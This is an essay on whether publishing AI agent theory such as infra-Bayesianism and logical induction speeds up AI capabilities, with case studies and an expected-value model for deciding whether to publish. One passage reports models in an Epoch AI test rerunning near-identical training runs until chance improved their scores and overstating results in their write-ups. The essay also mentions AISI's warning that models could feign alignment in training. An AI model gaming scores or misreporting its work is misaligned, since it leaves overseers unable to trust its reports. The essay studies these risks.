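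In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers a learner that may give several answers at once. A set of answers counts as correct if it contains the actual outcome and nothing that the true rule forbids. For example, if a file of Python code begins with "2=", the next character has to be another "=", but after "2==" many characters are possible. A learner that always listed every character would fail because it would include forbidden ones.

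Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes a learner must make over N rounds can only stay below a fixed number, grow like √N or grow like N, depending on the set of possible rules. Over a million rounds, growth like √N means roughly a thousand mistakes. She assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers, although a rule can leave much undetermined. The result shows what is possible in principle but doesn't provide a fast algorithm. When she announced the paper, she wrote that her attempts to get efficient algorithms from this framework had not produced much, and that she was more optimistic about other approaches.

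### Infra-Bayesianism in language models

Developers might be able to apply the theory without building a new kind of AI. A commenter on LessWrong argued that an infra-Bayesian system able to compete with language models would mostly involve a change in how developers fine-tune them. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to carry out tasks. The commenter thought infra-Bayesian ideas might change how developers measure or reduce error in this second stage, so that the model generalises more cautiously. The commenter couldn't see what infra-Bayesianism would add to the first stage, which already produces a system that learns well from context.

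If this is right, a general pessimism about uncertainty would carry over, but few of the theorems would. That makes a large jump in capabilities less likely. But a company could adopt a small change to fine-tuning much sooner than a replacement for deep learning, and a model that made fewer reckless mistakes would be worth more to the company's customers. Another participant thought the commenter lacked imagination and suggested that networks similar to today's could instead learn an explicit model of the world and plan with it, though neither of them had a working system as evidence.

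Kosoy replied that she doesn't see safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI. She declined to speculate in public about rough but workable implementations of infra-Bayesianism because doing so seemed "exfohazardous", meaning that spreading the information could be harmful.

### Kosoy's case for theory first

Kosoy explained her general approach in a 2023 essay, *AI Alignment Metastrategy*. She wants the world to stop other work on AI capabilities as far as possible while researchers develop a theory of agents, test it cautiously and eventually build an AI that can defend against dangerous ones. Ideally, researchers would leave theoretical results that could be used directly to improve capabilities until as late as possible.

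Kosoy's own plans don't seem to follow this order. Her 2026 announcement puts more powerful efficient learners first, then agents that seek reward, and only later the theory behind her proposal for learning a person's values. She may have little choice if the later work depends on the earlier. In that case, the ordering rule offers less protection than it seems to, even if researchers can tell which results are dangerous, and Soares thought they often could not.

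Kosoy accepts that irresponsible people could use some theoretical discoveries, but thinks theory is less dangerous than the trial and error of AI companies. Only some theorems have dangerous uses, and someone usually has to do further work to turn them into a system. This argument is good when applied to the 2025 regret bounds, which have no fast algorithm. It is weaker for the 2026 papers, which describe their algorithms step by step, although those algorithms solve only toy problems. AI is also making the further work easier. She reports that Gemini and Claude wrote most of the first paper apart from its introduction, using notes that contained the algorithms and proof sketches but not every detail of the proofs.

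She also argues that people have a better chance of foreseeing and avoiding the risks of dangerous advances if those advances are based on solid theory. This holds only for developers who keep to the theory's assumptions. Deep Q-learning shows how easily developers can build a practical system that isn't covered by the proof that inspired it, and a developer in a hurry would have even less reason to wait for a new proof.

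One reader of the *Metastrategy* essay objected that Kosoy had conflated going slowly with relying on mathematics. The reader favoured machine learning and psychology, saw no evidence that mathematics was safer, and doubted that a precise definition of agency would help get a real AGI to do what people want. Kosoy answers such doubts in the essay itself, arguing that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at the theory before trying anything else. That argument supports doing the research but leaves open how much of it to publish.

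Kosoy publishes theorems but keeps some of her guesses about applications to herself. When Petillo suggested that developers might add something like reinforcement learning to language models, she agreed that it would be that or something else, then stopped, because what would make AI more powerful is "not good information to have out there". This fits her view that much of the danger lies in turning theory into practice. But other people can do that without her help, and she has told them that her sequence predictors might one day explain or replace deep learning.

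## How much does theory of this kind contribute to AI capabilities?

Theory of this kind has so far made very little identifiable contribution to AI capabilities. Engineers built today's AI mostly by scaling up neural networks and by trial and error, and no leading developer has announced a system based on logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. This suggests that such results are safe to publish, but learning theory has occasionally produced widely used algorithms, and a theory with no practical use would not help alignment either.

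### Deep learning without a theory

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research and publishes a list of problems it wants solved. *Learning Theory*, the part of the list closest to Kosoy's work, points out that developers control only a few settings when they train a model, and that nobody has a concise theory that predicts the result. Researchers have measured how performance improves with model size and computing power, but they can't fully explain why it improves in that pattern. AISI concludes that without such a theory people are "essentially building AGI through trial-and-error".

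One of the puzzles on AISI's list is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training so that they keep a similar average and spread. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, arguing that it worked by stopping each layer's inputs from shifting while earlier layers learned. Engineers soon used it in most image-recognition networks. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that it still helped when they put such shifts back in, so the technique had spread with an explanation that was probably wrong.

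Ideas mattered as well as scale, but they were often engineers' ideas. OpenAI's Image GPT fed pictures to a transformer one pixel at a time. In 2020 Google researchers cut the picture into square patches instead, an idea that required no theory of agents. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16. Because a transformer compares every item with every other, using patches cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 65,000.

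### Who uses the theory

Logical induction has been public for ten years and has no known use in commercial AI, though other theorists have built on it, for example in a 2023 account of rational choice by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer. Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents have so far involved toy problems. AISI has proposed studying whether a measure of difficulty from Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* could predict how well a neural network resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Nobody has yet shown that the measure can predict this.

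The LessWrong commenter who thought infra-Bayesianism might change fine-tuning did not expect explicitly Bayesian systems to match large neural networks at predicting language soon, and doubted that theorems about environments without traps were relevant to making a language-model agent safe. Another participant doubted that today's language models do anything like logical induction internally.

Published papers are a less reliable guide to what companies use than they once were. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A company that found a use for infra-Bayesianism might also keep it secret. But the leading companies published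 much more freely in the years after logical induction appeared, and they showed no interest in it then.

### What this means for alignment

If the mathematics is never applied to real systems, it can't make them more capable, but it can't make them safe either. The reader of Kosoy's *AI Alignment Metastrategy* who preferred machine learning and psychology also doubted that anyone could work mathematically "all the way from atoms to human values" in an implementable form. This reader pointed out that those fields use mathematics without depending on provable statements. Another reader asked whether this showed that aligning AI needs no more rigour than those fields use, or that they are too immature to align it. The first reader agreed that the practices of other fields don't settle the question.

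Trial and error works for capabilities because engineers can measure the result, and a model that scores badly usually wastes only time and money. It works less well for alignment because, as AISI warns, a model might behave exactly like an aligned one in training and then pursue harmful goals after deployment. This supports Soares's view that people need better theory to make AGI safe but not to build it.

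But this only shows that alignment needs theory more than capabilities do. A theory good enough to align real systems might still improve them. AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models, and it asks for an efficient prior like the one Kosoy is looking for. Such a prior could also make AI more capable.

Kosoy has compared the theory she wants to information theory, which engineers use to build communication systems. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved how much data a noisy channel can carry with almost no errors. His proof didn't provide a practical code, and engineers didn't get close to the limit until the 1990s, but they used the theory throughout to send more data. If a theory of agents succeeded in the same way, engineers would use it to build better agents. So the argument that the theory is harmless because nobody can apply it is strongest if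 Kosoy's programme fails.

### Boosting

Boosting is a clear case of an abstract question about learning that led to a widely used algorithm. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered a program that, whatever mix of examples it gets, can find a rule slightly better than guessing, such as one that is right 60% of the time. They asked whether there must then also be an efficient program that finds a rule that is right almost all the time.

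In 1990 Robert Schapire proved that a method that reliably finds rules slightly better than guessing can be used to build rules with error as low as you like. His construction trains one rule on ordinary examples. It trains a second on a mix of examples that the first gets right exactly half the time, so the second has to learn something the first did not. It trains a third on examples where the first two disagree, then takes a majority vote of all three. If each rule is wrong at most 40% of the time on the examples it was trained for, the vote is wrong at most 3 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.4³ = 35.2% of the time. Repeating the process with these votes in place of the original rules brings the error below 3% after five rounds in all, using up to 243 basic rules.

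Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced a practical version, AdaBoost, in 1995. It gives every training example a weight and raises the weights of those the latest rule got wrong. If a rule misclassifies three of ten equally weighted examples, AdaBoost adjusts the weights so that those three make up half the total, and errors on them count for more when the next rule is trained. The final prediction is a vote in which more accurate rules count for more. Earlier methods required knowing in advance how much better than guessing the rules would be, but AdaBoost measures this during training.

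In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost to build a face detector fast enough for live video. Later forms of boosting became a standard way to make predictions from tables of data. The competition site Kaggle described 29 winning entries on its blog in 2015, and 17 of them used a boosting program called XGBoost.

AdaBoost appeared about seven years after the original question, within the five to ten years in which Soares feared that others might build on an insight. Freund and Schapire derived it from a method by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth that predicts by weighted vote, reduces the weight of voters that were wrong, and has a proven limit on its mistakes. Kosoy's main sequence predictor similarly takes a vote among candidates and discards those that were wrong. Her algorithms solve only toy problems, but given this precedent, that is weak evidence that nothing practical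 will come of them.

However, boosting probably did little to bring AGI closer, since the main advances in language models didn't depend on it. Another theoretical result is more closely connected to those advances. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford proved a lower bound on how much a cautious change to an agent's policy will improve its expected reward. John Schulman and colleagues extended this result in 2015 and used approximations to turn it into a practical method for neural networks. They introduced a simpler version, proximal policy optimisation, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT on human feedback. The theory helped inspire these practical methods, although they don't keep its guarantee of improvement.

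### AIXI's practical legacy

AIXI has led to only a few small working systems. Around 2010, Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter, David Silver and colleagues built an approximation that replaced AIXI's enormous set of hypotheses with rules for predicting the next bit from a limited number of earlier bits. It planned by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. The program learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. That was impressive for so general a method, but today's leading systems were not developed from it.

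The people who worked on AIXI had much more influence than the program. Shane Legg, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory under Hutter, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Silver and Veness worked there on the system that learned to play Atari games, and Silver led the development of AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Those systems relied on neural networks, so AIXI wasn't the technical basis for them. Studying the theory may have helped convince Legg that people could work on general intelligence, but he might have founded an AI company anyway. A search for machine-learning papers that use the theory would miss this kind of influence.

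### How representative are these cases?

Boosting is famous because it worked, so it is a poor guide to how often theory produces useful methods. A fair estimate would take everything learning theorists published in a given year, such as 1990, and count how many results led to a method that engineers adopted. The proportion would probably be small. The sceptical examples are also selected by outcome. Batch normalisation is a well-known case because the explanation for it failed, and choosing proximal policy optimisation instead would give a different impression.

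If one result in a thousand led to something as useful as AdaBoost, a researcher with a typical result could mostly ignore the danger, but a field that published a thousand results should expect about one such case. The average is also a poor guide to the risk of a result that is unusually close to practice. An efficient algorithm for learning in unfamiliar environments deserves more caution than a proof that some algorithm exists. Because agent theorists study general intelligence itself, a practical success in their field could matter more for AGI than a better face detector did.

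### What AI progress in 2026 changes

AI is improving so quickly that new theory may not have time to affect how people build AGI. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. METR's study of Anthropic concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration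 probably came from AI doing AI research.

If AGI arrives in two years, a theorem that takes seven years to become an algorithm won't affect it, as Soares conceded in 2018. But AI can now prove difficult theorems and write working code, which could shorten that delay considerably. Doubling the speed would cut it to three and a half years, which is still too long, but quadrupling it would cut it to less than two. In the LessWrong discussion, Kosoy thought it more likely than not that AGI was more than fifteen years away, which would leave enough time for the theorem to become an algorithm even without a speedup.

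AI doesn't speed up every step equally. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In METR's tests, models did worse where success was hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

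*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. It compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after a correction for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance gave them better scores, and their write-ups overstated the results.

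Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper also failed to match it fully. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement the method after several failed experiments. Models that struggled to reproduce a published, practical method would probably have struggled more to turn an abstract theorem into a competitive system. The test covers only one method, though, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast.

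The uneven progress could make publication riskier. An AI agent can try thousands of ways to turn a published theorem into a learning algorithm and keep whichever scores best, but it has no comparable score for whether the resulting system's goals match what its makers intended. But a computer can check a proof, so AI could also speed up the theoretical part of Kosoy's agenda, even if people still have to judge whether the assumptions describe a real system.

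### The Alignment Project

AISI wants more of this research. It leads the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, and invites work on learning theory and agent foundations in the fund's list of research problems, which cites infra-Bayesianism and several of Kosoy's other ideas. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 42 countries and total funding of £27 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, calling for outside researchers to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". Anthropic and Microsoft also back the fund. Applications are now closed, and *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

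One of the first grants funds work in which safety and capabilities overlap closely. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the transformer makes training faster and improves performance.

The project's published rules barely address this overlap. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Applicants have to consider potential risks to the research plan and explain how they will share their findings, but no criterion covers whether a result might speed up AI capabilities. Individual funders may apply their own criteria. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that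 funders will decide on publication limits case by case, depending on the source of funding and the type of project. Researchers own what they produce, but the project receives a free worldwide licence that it can extend to others.

### A simple test for publishing

A researcher deciding whether to publish could estimate how many days publication might save in alignment work and how many days sooner it might bring AGI, multiply each number by its probability, and compare the results.

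In an example with invented figures, publishing a result has a 10% chance of saving 180 days of alignment work and a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by 180 days. The expected gain is 18 days and the expected loss is 1.8 days, so publishing gains 16.2 days on net. The gain and loss would be equal if the 1% chance were of bringing AGI forward by 1,800 days, or about five years, or if both chances were 10% with the original 180 days.

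Low practical relevance can reduce both the chance that a result helps alignment and the chance that it helps capabilities, so it doesn't settle whether to publish. If those chances fall from 10% and 1% to 1% and 0.1%, the expected benefit of publishing is still ten times the expected harm, but the difference between them shrinks to about a day and a half. If the chances start equal and fall together, the benefit and harm still cancel. The case for publishing therefore depends on having a reason to think the result will help alignment more than capabilities.

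The calculation assumes that nobody else will find the result. If an AI company would discover it six months later anyway, publishing now gives the company at most a six-month head start. Alignment researchers might also find it themselves, but there are far fewer of them, so secrecy could delay them longer than it delays the company. AI that proves theorems makes independent discovery more likely.

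A withheld result can also leak. If the chance of a leak is 30%, withholding the result in the first example avoids only about 1.3 of the 1.8 days of expected harm, while alignment researchers may still lose most of the 18-day benefit.

Waiting also keeps the choice open, as Soares pointed out. Suppose both chances are 10% and independent, so that publishing now has an expected gain of zero, and that waiting a year would halve the benefit but show for certain whether the result is dangerous. The researcher could then publish only if it was harmless, for an expected gain of 90% of 9 days, or 8.1 days. A year's wait would rarely settle the question completely, and if AGI is close, it could eliminate most of the benefit.

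A day lost before AGI may also matter more than a day saved on one theoretical problem. If AGI arrives a day sooner, everyone working on safety loses a day, including people negotiating treaties and testing models. A day saved on the theoretical problem helps only if the solution turns out to matter and the people who build AGI use it. If a day of delay to AGI is worth ten days of progress on that problem, the 1.8 days in the first example count as 18, and the example no longer supports publishing.
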